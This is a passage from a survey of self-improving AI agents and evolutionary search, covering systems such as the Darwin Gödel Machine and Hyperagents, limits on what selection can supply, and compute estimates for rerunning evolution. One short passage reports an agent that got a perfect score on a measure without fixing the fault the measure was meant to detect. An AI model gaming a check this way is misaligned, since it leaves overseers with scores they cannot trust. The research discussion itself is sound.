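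Some of the improvements also carried over between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. Polyglot exercises mostly involve a single file, so evolving on them may have done little to favor tools for large projects.

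### What the agents could not change

The language model's weights, the benchmarks, their scoring, and the rules for choosing parents and admitting agents to the archive all stayed fixed. The agents also could not change the step in which o1 decided what to improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could edit its own search rules or even train a new model, but both would take far more computation.

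*Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents* notes that Python can express any computable process, which gives the system the potential to build any computable machine. But the starting agent could already write any Python program. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* argues more generally that if the models, data and feedback available to such a system stay fixed, a fixed program with access to the same resources could simulate all of its self-edits. Self-editing can still make an agent much more efficient or reliable, and the benchmarks measure such gains.

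Agents can also cheat on a fixed benchmark. In a separate experiment, one agent earned a perfect score on a measure without fixing the fault the measure was meant to detect.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to select high-scoring agents as parents, but a high-scoring agent is not necessarily a good parent. Its code may be hard to extend, while a weaker agent may have a new tool that later agents can build on. In evolutionary terms, the score measures an agent's fitness, but the search also needs evolvability, the capacity to produce better descendants.

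The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology introduced in 2025, estimates an agent's evolvability from its descendants' performance. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the method combines results from the agent's whole clade, meaning its branch of the family tree. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants average 30%, while another solves 40% and its descendants average 55%. If both have the same number of children, the Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to choose the first as a parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose the second.

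An early estimate may rest on only a few descendants. To allow for this uncertainty, the system draws a success rate for each clade at random from the range that the results so far make plausible, then expands the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so its agent is still chosen occasionally.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure for every agent would be enough to simulate the Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value by creating and testing descendants. The measure also depends on the descendants' benchmark performance, so a high value does not show that they are improving at an increasing rate.

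### Sharing discoveries between branches

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent has one parent. If one branch of the family tree develops a useful search tool and another develops a better way of editing files, no child can inherit both. Genetic programming can combine code from two parents through crossover, though this often breaks working code.

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) combine branches by sharing information. Their system chooses two parents in each round, favouring agents that score well and solve different tasks from other agents. Each parent receives a record of both parents' code changes, along with a task each has failed and what went wrong, and uses this information to edit its own code.

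Weng and colleagues compared group evolution with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both systems produced the same number of agents, and each cost about $13,000 to run on SWE-bench. Group evolution scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, while their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7% and 68.3%. Group evolution's best SWE-bench agent had inherited from 17 earlier agents and contained eight of the nine most useful new tools. The other system's best agent had inherited from nine agents and contained five of those tools.

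The group system also repaired deliberately inserted bugs in an average of 1.4 rounds, while the other system needed 5. But the test favoured the group system, because its faulty agent could learn from a working partner.

Weng and colleagues point out that their best agent nearly matched OpenHands, a human-designed agent that scored 71.8% on SWE-bench. But OpenHands used GPT-5 and the evolved agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison doesn't show which scaffold is better. Their agent's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is better evidence, because both systems used the same models at the same stages. That lead supports sharing between branches, a rule that people designed and the agents could not change.

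### Editing the improver

An agent that gets better at a task other than programming, such as writing poetry, may not get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating the part that does the task from the part that makes changes, which is called the meta agent. Both belong to one program, and the meta agent can edit all of it, including itself. At first, its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It also receives earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

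With this change, the system did about as well at programming as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Across five runs, its median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with 30.7% for the original. The benefits were clearer in two other areas, which were predicting whether a conference had accepted AI research papers and writing reward functions, which score a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. The researchers developed the robotics agents on making the robot walk forward, then tested them on making it raise its body as high as possible.

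| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

These are medians of five runs on tasks that the search had not used. Hyperagents clearly beat the original Darwin Gödel Machine and both of their restricted versions, but their lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. They therefore seem to have replaced some human engineering without clearly improving on it. On the robot task, they usually found that jumping raises the body higher than standing tall, which the hand-adapted version often missed.

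The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review overstates how much better the agent became at judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. One later agent, which accepted 94% of the papers, judged 52% of them correctly during the search. So an agent could have scored about 0.5 just by using the right format, without any judgement. A human-designed reviewing agent scored 0.630.

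### Whether the skill of improving transfers

The most informative experiment in *Hyperagents* tested meta agents on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to math olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, froze their meta agents, and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a good grader. They then measured how much the best grader improved on the first. Because the meta agents were frozen, the improvement reflected skill they already had.

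| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same kind of test. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to methods that hyperagents had developed in the earlier runs. One had written code to record scores and compare them across rounds. It also kept notes on what had and hadn't worked, and in one it recorded that a recent change had made the agent accept almost every paper.

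These graders also started at zero because their answers were in the wrong format, so part of the transferred skill may have been noticing and fixing that. But the right format alone can't raise the score to 0.63, because the score is the share of solutions to which the agent and an expert give the same grade. The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn a general skill of improving agents.

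The advantage did not last in a longer test, where the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds. Those that began with the transferred agents reached a median of 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Starting with both a transferred meta agent and a human-designed grader gave the best result, 0.700, compared with 0.670 for the human-designed grader alone.

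### An agent that designs optimisers

In September 2026, Yu, Gong and colleagues' *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* applied a similar method to optimisation programs in which a trained neural network adjusts an evolutionary algorithm while it runs. This adds another layer to the earlier attempts to evolve the improver. A task agent rewrites the optimisation program, while a hyper agent rewrites the task agent's instructions and its own.

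The score is the share of the possible improvement that an optimiser achieves. If the objective starts at 100, its minimum is 0 and the optimiser reduces it to 20, the score is 0.8. This lets the agents compare results on problems with very different scales. Each search lasted 100 rounds and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights did not change.

Yu and colleagues report that the evolved optimisers outperformed the leading human-designed ones on three kinds of problem, with a "performance leap" of 121.7%, 114.7% and 104.3%. These figures measure the optimisers' performance, not how well the hyper agent improves them.

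The system also gives selection little influence over the hyper agent. It stores every optimiser in a tree and chooses promising ones to develop further. But according to the pseudocode, edited versions of the hyper agent and task agent replace the old ones in every round, before the evaluator has tested the optimiser they produce. A harmful change to the hyper agent therefore stays until a later version corrects it. The Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress on SWE-bench when it always built on its latest agent in this way, though its agents could lose the ability to edit code, a danger that may be smaller here.

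### Faster improvement or higher scores

A system's score can rise without the system getting better at improving itself, because any search that keeps its best result tends to score higher over time, even if the agent making the edits never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine nearly doubled its SWE-bench score when the starting agent made every edit. Gains can also slow while a system is getting better at improving itself, because the remaining tasks are usually harder.

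Changes made by the researchers can also look like acceleration. Weng and colleagues report that group evolution pulled ahead in the middle and later stages, and suggest that it had by then built up a useful variety of agents. But they also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 two-thirds of the way through the SWE-bench run and halfway through the Polyglot run. They made the same switch in the comparison system, so it doesn't explain the lead, but it makes the shape of the curve hard to interpret.

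Schmidhuber and colleagues addressed the problem directly in the 1990s with the success-story algorithm, which Ren and colleagues describe in their survey. The algorithm undoes earlier self-modifications unless they have led to a lasting acceleration in reward. The recent systems select mainly for an agent's own score or the scores of its descendants.

The transfer test in *Hyperagents* comes closest to measuring the rate of improvement, because it gives old and new meta agents the same task and the same number of rounds. The new ones are better, but the test compares only two stages, the beginning of a run and one later point. Acceleration would require the meta agents' skill to keep growing by larger amounts, or in less time, over many generations.

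The longer test shows no sign of acceleration. A frozen meta agent had already produced graders that scored 0.630 after 50 rounds, and 200 rounds with self-editing allowed raised the median only to 0.640. The human-designed grader scored 0.670, so grading may leave little room for improvement, which makes this only weak evidence against acceleration. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

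## What the systems share and where each stops

Each of these systems searched only part of its own design, and people had fixed the rest in advance.

| System | What varies | What writes the variants | What scores them | What people fixed | Where progress stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | Small programs | Random edits, crossover | Test cases or a simulator | Functions, data types, tests | Short programs |
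| Evolution strategies | Network weights | Random noise | Task scores | Architecture, usually pretrained weights | About 5 million weights from a random start |
| Tierra | Self-copying programs | Copying errors | Survival | Instruction set, memory, first program | Novelty dwindled in long runs |
| Avida | Self-copying programs | Random mutations | Extra speed for nine functions | The functions and rewards | No reward for a tenth function |
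| POET | Obstacle courses and walkers | Random changes | Difficulty, novelty, walking | Physics, the walker's body | New courses ran out or came more slowly |
| Eurisko | Concepts and heuristics | Other heuristics | Task results and Lenat | Starting concepts for each subject | Each new subject needed new hand-entered concepts |
| AutoML-Zero | Learning algorithms | Random edits | Small learning tasks | Operations, program format, training loop | Small networks and known techniques |
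| Lion's search | Optimisers | Random edits | Short training runs | Starting program, available functions | Gains often vanished on larger tasks |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | Language models | The user's evaluator | Problem, evaluator, starting program | Problems with no automatic test |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | The agent itself | Coding benchmarks | Model weights, benchmarks, selection rules | 50% on SWE-bench, with no sign of acceleration |

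Part of this pattern has a general explanation. An evolutionary search usually gets information about its goal only from scores, and we can calculate how much information those scores can provide.

### How much information selection supplies

Suppose a search makes 1,000 candidates in each generation and keeps only the best one as the parent of the next. Apart from random choices unrelated to the goal, the course of the search depends only on which candidate wins. Selecting one winner from *k* candidates supplies at most log₂ *k* bits of information, so each generation here supplies at most about 10 bits. After 10,000 generations, the total is at most about 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes. Larger generations help very little, since selecting from a million candidates supplies at most about 20 bits.

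Most searches gain much less information per round than the maximum. The bit-string search chooses between one parent and one child, so it can gain at most one bit per round and needs at least 100 rounds to find a 100-bit target. It takes about 1,070. On AutoML-Zero's simplest linear task, about one program in 10 million was good enough. Picking one program out of 10 million takes about 23 bits, so a score that reliably identified the better half of the remaining programs could have found it in about 23 steps. Evolution was about five times as efficient as random search, so it still had to test roughly 2 million programs.

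Evolution strategies use the score of every copy, so their limit is higher. Suppose 30 copies of a language model each attempt 200 problems at every update, and a copy's score is the number it gets right. Each score carries fewer than 8 bits, so 500 updates supply at most about 115,000 bits, or 14 kilobytes. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a million times as much. Selection on this scale can adjust a model that gradient descent has already trained, but it could not have supplied most of what the weights contain.

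The bound limits how much information the scores contribute, not how complex the result can be. When a language model writes the mutations, most of the information can come from the model's training. In the image-classifier example, AlphaEvolve's model was already biased toward AdamW over Adam, and the evaluator only had to confirm that the change helped. AlphaEvolve also includes scores in its prompts, so the model gets more information from the evaluator than which candidate won.

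Archives raise the limit too. In a MAP-Elites grid with 1,000 squares, each test determines which square a candidate belongs in and whether it stays there. Each test can therefore provide up to 11 bits, compared with 10 bits per thousand candidates when only one survives. But much of this information describes how candidates behave, which helps only if the behaviour is relevant to the task, as a robot's finishing position was in the maze.

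### What recombination adds

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay argued that recombination allows much faster progress than mutation alone. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, and its fitness is the number of correct bits. A population gains at most about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but with recombination it can gain on the order of √*G* bits, which is 100 for a genome of 10,000 bits.

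A simplified version shows why. A large population of random 10,000-bit strings has an average score of 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 40. If the survivors only copy themselves, repeated selection soon fills the population with copies of a few good strings, and further progress depends on new mutations. If each child instead takes each of its bits from a randomly chosen survivor, the children have the higher average and almost the original spread, so the next round of selection gains nearly 40 again. Progress slows near the end, but the population gets almost every bit right in about 200 generations.

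This is consistent with the log₂ *k* bound, which assumes a single winner. Choosing 500 survivors out of 1,000 can supply up to about 995 bits, and recombination brings together traits selected in different lineages.

Recombination also increases how much information a population can keep despite harmful mutations. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins imagines a prisoner who breeds fruit flies and sends a message in their genomes only by choosing which flies reproduce. If each bit has a one in 1,000 chance of mutating and the better half of the flies breed, his formulas give a limit of about 700 bits for a population of identical copies. With free recombination, the limit is about 115,000 bits, spread over a genome so long that each bit is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The limit is proportional to 1/*u* without recombination and 1/*u*² with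 it, where *u* is the mutation rate.

*Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* estimates that selection in mammals can maintain at most about 100 million meaningful DNA bases, given an error rate of one in 100 million. This follows the 1/*u* rule, so the estimate would be far too low if Watkins's model described mammals well.

Both MacKay and Watkins assume that a correct bit adds the same amount to fitness whatever the other bits are. This is unrealistic for organisms, whose genes interact, and even more so for programs. In the *x*² + *x* + 1 example, most of the possible children were worse than the better parent. A language model can avoid some of this difficulty by adapting a borrowed idea to the program receiving it, as the agents in group evolution did when they used one another's discoveries to rewrite their own code.

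### Valiant's model of evolvability

A search may have enough selection to find its target in principle but no practical way of reaching it. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) treats evolution as a restricted form of learning and asks which targets it can reach without exponential time or an exponentially large population.

In his model, an organism faces situations described by *n* yes-or-no conditions, and an unknown ideal function gives the best response to each. A candidate scores 1 for each response that matches the ideal and −1 for each that doesn't, and its performance is its average score. In each generation, the search tests a limited number of variants on a limited sample of situations. It picks one that performs clearly better than the parent or, if there are none, one that performs about as well. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function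 in the class, from any starting point, with resources that grow only as a polynomial in *n* and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

If all combinations of conditions are equally common, one evolvable class is the set of rules that answer yes only when every condition in some unknown set holds. Mutations add, remove or swap a condition. If the ideal rule requires conditions 1, 2 and 3, a first candidate that always answers yes is wrong seven times out of eight. Adding condition 4, which is irrelevant, reduces its errors to one in two, because it now answers no half the time. Evolution can later add the right conditions and drop the irrelevant one, since each step raises the score by a detectable amount. Rules in an evolvable class may still be impractical to evolve. Valiant's proof uses (*n*/ε)<sup>6</sup> sampled situations per test, where *n* is the number of conditions and ε is the permitted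 error. That is 10<sup>18</sup> situations for 100 conditions and an error of 0.1, though fewer may be enough.

Parity functions are not evolvable. The ideal response is yes if an odd number of the conditions in an unknown set hold. A guessed set with 49 of the 50 relevant conditions gives the right answer half the time, as does every other wrong set. Candidates that aren't parity functions don't help either. With 100 conditions there are 2<sup>100</sup> parity functions, and any two have zero correlation. The squares of a candidate's correlations with all of them therefore add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation of 0.001 or more with at most a million of them. In a test on a million situations, chance alone changes the score by about 0.001, so smaller correlations are hard to detect. The search would need on the order of 10<sup>24</sup> candidates to have a good chance of detecting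 anything.

The difficulty comes from the score, because the examples themselves contain enough information to find the answer. Each situation, together with its correct response, gives an equation about which conditions matter, so a learner that sees individual examples can solve for the unknown set after slightly more than 100 random ones. Michael Kearns proved that learners that can ask only for statistics about the examples, called statistical-query learners, need exponentially many queries to learn parity. Valiant later showed that statistical queries can simulate any evolutionary process in his model, so the same limit applies to evolution.

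According to *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011), Vitaly Feldman then showed that evolution in Valiant's model can learn exactly what a learner could find out by asking only how well its hypotheses correlate with the target. This limit depends on how candidates are scored. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, Feldman (2010) let candidates give responses between yes and no, and scored them by their squared error. Over a known distribution of situations, evolution can then learn everything that statistical queries can, which still excludes parity, and it improves steadily even if the target changes.

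### What the newer systems change

Valiant's result still applies if a language model only writes better mutations, because his proof covers any mutation operator that runs in polynomial time and any representation of the candidates. A language model that received only the scores for an unknown parity function would face the same limit as random edits. It could avoid the limit if it saw the examples, recognised the problem and wrote a program to solve the equations. AlphaEvolve's users can put a problem description in the prompt, which gives the language model information that Valiant's framework leaves out.

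Archives don't make parity evolvable either. Valiant notes that one genome in his model can represent a whole population, including variants stored for later use, so the limit already covers systems with archives. An archive can still speed up the search for an evolvable target or help the search leave a local optimum. Lexicase selection departs from the model by comparing candidates on individual test cases. But a wrong parity function passes about half the cases, and passing a particular case doesn't indicate which condition to change.

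Changing environments make a larger difference because they can reward intermediate steps. If the environment first rewards the parity of one relevant condition, then of two, and so on, each stage requires testing at most 100 possible additions. Evolution could then find a set of 50 after testing fewer than 5,000 candidates. Valiant suggests that natural evolution built complex mechanisms through a series of such stages, each useful and easy enough to reach from the one before.

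The Avida experiments fit this account, since the logic function EQU evolved only when simpler functions also earned rewards. The researchers chose which functions to reward, whereas POET generated its own intermediate steps but could not direct them toward a chosen target.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation. They proved that all search algorithms that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible fitness function on a finite set of candidates. People sometimes cite the theorems as proof that evolutionary search can't be better than random search, but that claim is much broader than what Wolpert and Macready proved.

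Suppose, for example, that a search has three candidates, A, B and C, and each can score 0 or 1. There are then eight possible fitness functions. If the search tests A and gets a 1, four functions remain possible. B and C each score 1 in two of them, so the result gives no reason to prefer either. The same is true of larger sets, because for every function in which good candidates have good neighbours, there is another in which they have bad ones.

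Almost all of these functions are random tables. A typical one for 100-bit strings would need 2<sup>100</sup> separate entries, too many to write down. The fitness functions that people use have short descriptions, such as a circuit simulator or a rule for counting correct bits, and similar candidates often get similar scores. The theorems therefore don't rule out a large advantage on the problems people care about, but they imply that any such advantage depends on a match between the algorithm and the problem. Random edits exploit the similar scores of neighbouring candidates, and a language model also exploits what it has learned from human code, but neither would help on a random table.

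An archive doesn't change this result as long as the fitness function stays fixed. But the result doesn't always hold for systems whose candidates compete with one another. Wolpert and Macready showed in 2005 that some algorithms are better on average at finding a champion through self-play, because they make better choices about which opponents to test.

### Blind variation, evaluators and search spaces

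These theorems apply to broad classes of search, but the systems in the table stopped for different reasons. Experiments that change one component and keep the others fixed can help identify why a given system stopped.

Genetic programming and AutoML-Zero varied programs blindly, and most of the variants were useless. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer candidates and edits much longer programs. The tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit exactly, but a better source of variants clearly made longer programs practical. Evolution strategies also vary blindly, so training large networks with them takes a lot of compute unless only a few directions in parameter space matter.

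The search space can also limit what a system finds. POET kept producing new courses for much longer once it had a richer way to describe them. Lion's search could not have used functions missing from its language, even with better mutations. Restating a problem helped AlphaEvolve-style systems because it changed the space they searched.

When the evaluator is flawed, better search can make the outcome worse. Checking that every transaction was present would have fixed the evaluator that rewarded incomplete transaction schedules, but generating more candidates or using a stronger language model would not have.

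The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its scaffold intelligently, but its language model is fixed. The model seems to have been the main limit on its Polyglot performance, but on SWE-bench the scaffold mattered a great deal even with a newer model.

It is harder to say whether blind mutation or a world with too little to do stopped Tierra, because Ray's longest runs changed neither.

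## The argument from evolution and the compute it requires

Natural evolution worked on a far larger scale than any of these searches. AutoML-Zero's largest experiment could test up to 43 trillion programs in a standard run, while the computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have lived on Earth. Someone who expects artificial evolution to produce intelligence can therefore reply that nobody has run it for long enough.

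In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom asked how much computing a long enough run of an evolutionary algorithm would take. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known answer in 2020, estimating 10<sup>41</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. That is about 200 trillion times the largest estimate published by 2025 of the computing used to train an AI model. Cotra's figure is very uncertain, and it is an upper limit only if evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce humans.

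### Two arguments from the same fact

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and animals with brains show that intelligence is possible too. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably produce it too before long.

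Shulman and Bostrom found two different arguments here. They call one the argument from evolutionary algorithms:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat the necessary amount of selection within a human timescale.
4. Therefore, evolutionary algorithms will before long produce systems with human-level intelligence.

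The argument from problem difficulty shares the first two premises but includes no claim about computing power. According to this argument, a problem that blind evolution could solve can't be extremely difficult for engineers, whatever method they use, so they will solve it before long. This requires some confidence in engineers, and evolution provides no evidence to support that confidence. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough confidence in engineers doesn't need to appeal to evolution, since engineers might also solve problems that blind search could not.

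The failures of genetic programming and AutoML-Zero count mainly against the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Engineers could still build intelligent systems by another method, such as gradient descent.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both arguments assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. The existence of humans does not prove this, because every evolved observer will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rarely that happens. Even if it happened on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, anyone wondering about the question would live on one of those planets. This is an observation selection effect, and philosophers disagree about how to correct for it.

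Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some kind. If that kind is "evolved intelligent beings", every such observer will find that intelligence evolved on their planet under either hypothesis, so this finding is not evidence for either one.

Another rule, the self-indication assumption, favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If most planets with life produce intelligence, there should be about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers like us as there would be if only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> did. Someone who follows this rule will be practically certain that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if the biological evidence favours the opposite conclusion by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little biological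 evidence. The rule also makes a person certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they initially gave that idea any chance of being true.

Under the self-sampling assumption, evidence has to come from parts of evolutionary history that our existence did not guarantee.

### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large brains, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also use tools, and their ancestors separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, respectively. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line, so its appearance in other lines is evidence that this level of intelligence is not very hard to evolve.

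In slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman lists three possible explanations for these animals' intelligence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. The last step, from the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee to that of a human, may be hard. Or the wormlike ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually extensible nervous system that all of these animals inherited.

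Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the last possibility with eyes. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which were already present in a common ancestor, so their separate origins are not fully independent. The absence of a second human-level species doesn't settle the matter either, since humans have driven many species extinct and may have filled the niche first.

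The timing of evolution provides another clue. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If we hear only about the people who succeed, the hard locks all seem to have taken about the same time, even if one would normally take ten hours and another a million years. The time left at the end is also about as long as each hard lock took.

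Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Suppose that it required *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's habitable life. Among planets where all the steps happened in time, a share of about (4.5/5.6)<sup>*n*</sup> would have finished as early as Earth did. That share is about a fifth for seven steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. Evolution may therefore have needed a few very unlikely steps, but probably not hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. However, we can't tell from this model how unlikely any of the steps was.

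Luck of this kind would increase the compute needed to repeat evolution, because most reruns would fail. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's review of the anchor's critics, describes how the forecaster Ege Erdil tried to estimate the extra compute. Erdil began with a model by Hanson in which one planet in 10<sup>20</sup> gives rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. Simulating 10<sup>20</sup> planets would be infeasible, but running one simulation for longer is much more efficient. As long as success remains unlikely, the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available. Raising the chance by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> therefore takes a run about 2,000 times as long if there are six hard steps, or about 5 million times as long if there are three.

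Erdil put the adjustment at no more than a factor of about a million. No adjustment is needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last 10 million years, because Hanson's model places the last hard step much earlier.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that AI designers can skip the evolution of cells and metabolism, so they counted only nervous systems. They counted neurons instead of animals because most of the computation goes into scoring candidates, and scoring a brain probably requires running it.

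About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, there would be 10<sup>24</sup> insect neurons. This is probably too high, as many small insects have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom then multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup>. Humans barely affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them.

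The compute needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second of simulated time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes about 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take up to 10,000 times more than that, while models that treat groups of neurons as units can take as little as a thousandth of the compute of the simple model. Replaying a billion years in one year also requires running the simulation a billion times faster than real time.

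| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 | 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP/s | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP/s | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP/s | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP |
| Neurons in many compartments | about 10 billion | 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP |

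Shulman and Bostrom put the required speed at 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a slip, since it would allow each neuron only a thousandth of an operation per second. They also write that another century of Moore's law would not be enough. The fastest computer in 2012 ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would give about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP/s, roughly their printed lower end but far short of the 10<sup>34</sup> needed for one operation per second per neuron.

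The speed needed depends on how long the run lasts. A 1,000-year run would need a thousandth of the speed of a one-year run but the same total number of operations, so the total is more useful for comparisons with other estimates.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra estimated the total directly, in a derivation that Sempere quotes in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. About 10<sup>21</sup> nematodes, a group of tiny worms, are alive at any time. She assumed that each one's nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for all of them. Today's 7 billion people, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, add 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, but the human population was tiny for most of history. Multiplying 10<sup>16</sup> seconds by 10<sup>25</sup>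 FLOP/s gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

This is close to the lowest total in the table. Shulman and Bostrom's 10<sup>25</sup> neurons, at one operation per second each, also perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, and the totals differ by a factor of three because the estimates assume different lengths of time. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because one estimate is based on insects and the other on worms. More detailed neuron models would make Shulman and Bostrom's total thousands to billions of times as high.

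Cotra used the figure in a forecast of when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She compared the training with six biological quantities, which she called anchors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the typical cost and the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | Basis | Typical cost in FLOP | Weight |
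|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity up to the age of 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within about 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
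| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. The evolution anchor had little weight in the forecast, but it mattered more to readers such as Sempere who doubted the other comparisons and still accepted that a full rerun of evolution ought to work.

### How far away 10<sup>41</sup> is

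Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run in 2025 was about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Some newer models have probably used more, though developers rarely publish the figures. At Cotra's rate of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, the animals of the past would have performed that much computation in 50 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt find this hard to take seriously, and they cite an estimate that GPT-4 used about two seconds' worth.

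The gap between the largest run and the evolution anchor is about 14 orders of magnitude. If training runs kept growing fivefold every year, they would close it in about 20 years, but such growth almost certainly can't last that long. A thousandfold increase in spending on a single run would cover only 3 of the 14 orders. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by 6 orders, which would take 50 years. The remaining 5 orders would have to come from better algorithms, which is roughly the most Cotra's model allowed for this anchor.

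These estimates also assume that none of the computation is wasted. An evolutionary run that turned out to have a bad fitness function or too narrow a search space would have to start again.

### The cost of a world

Sempere objects that neurons do nothing informative without a world to react to. Training AlphaGo involved simulating the Go board as well as the network, and a rerun of evolution would likewise have to simulate the animals' surroundings. How much compute this adds depends on how detailed the surroundings have to be.

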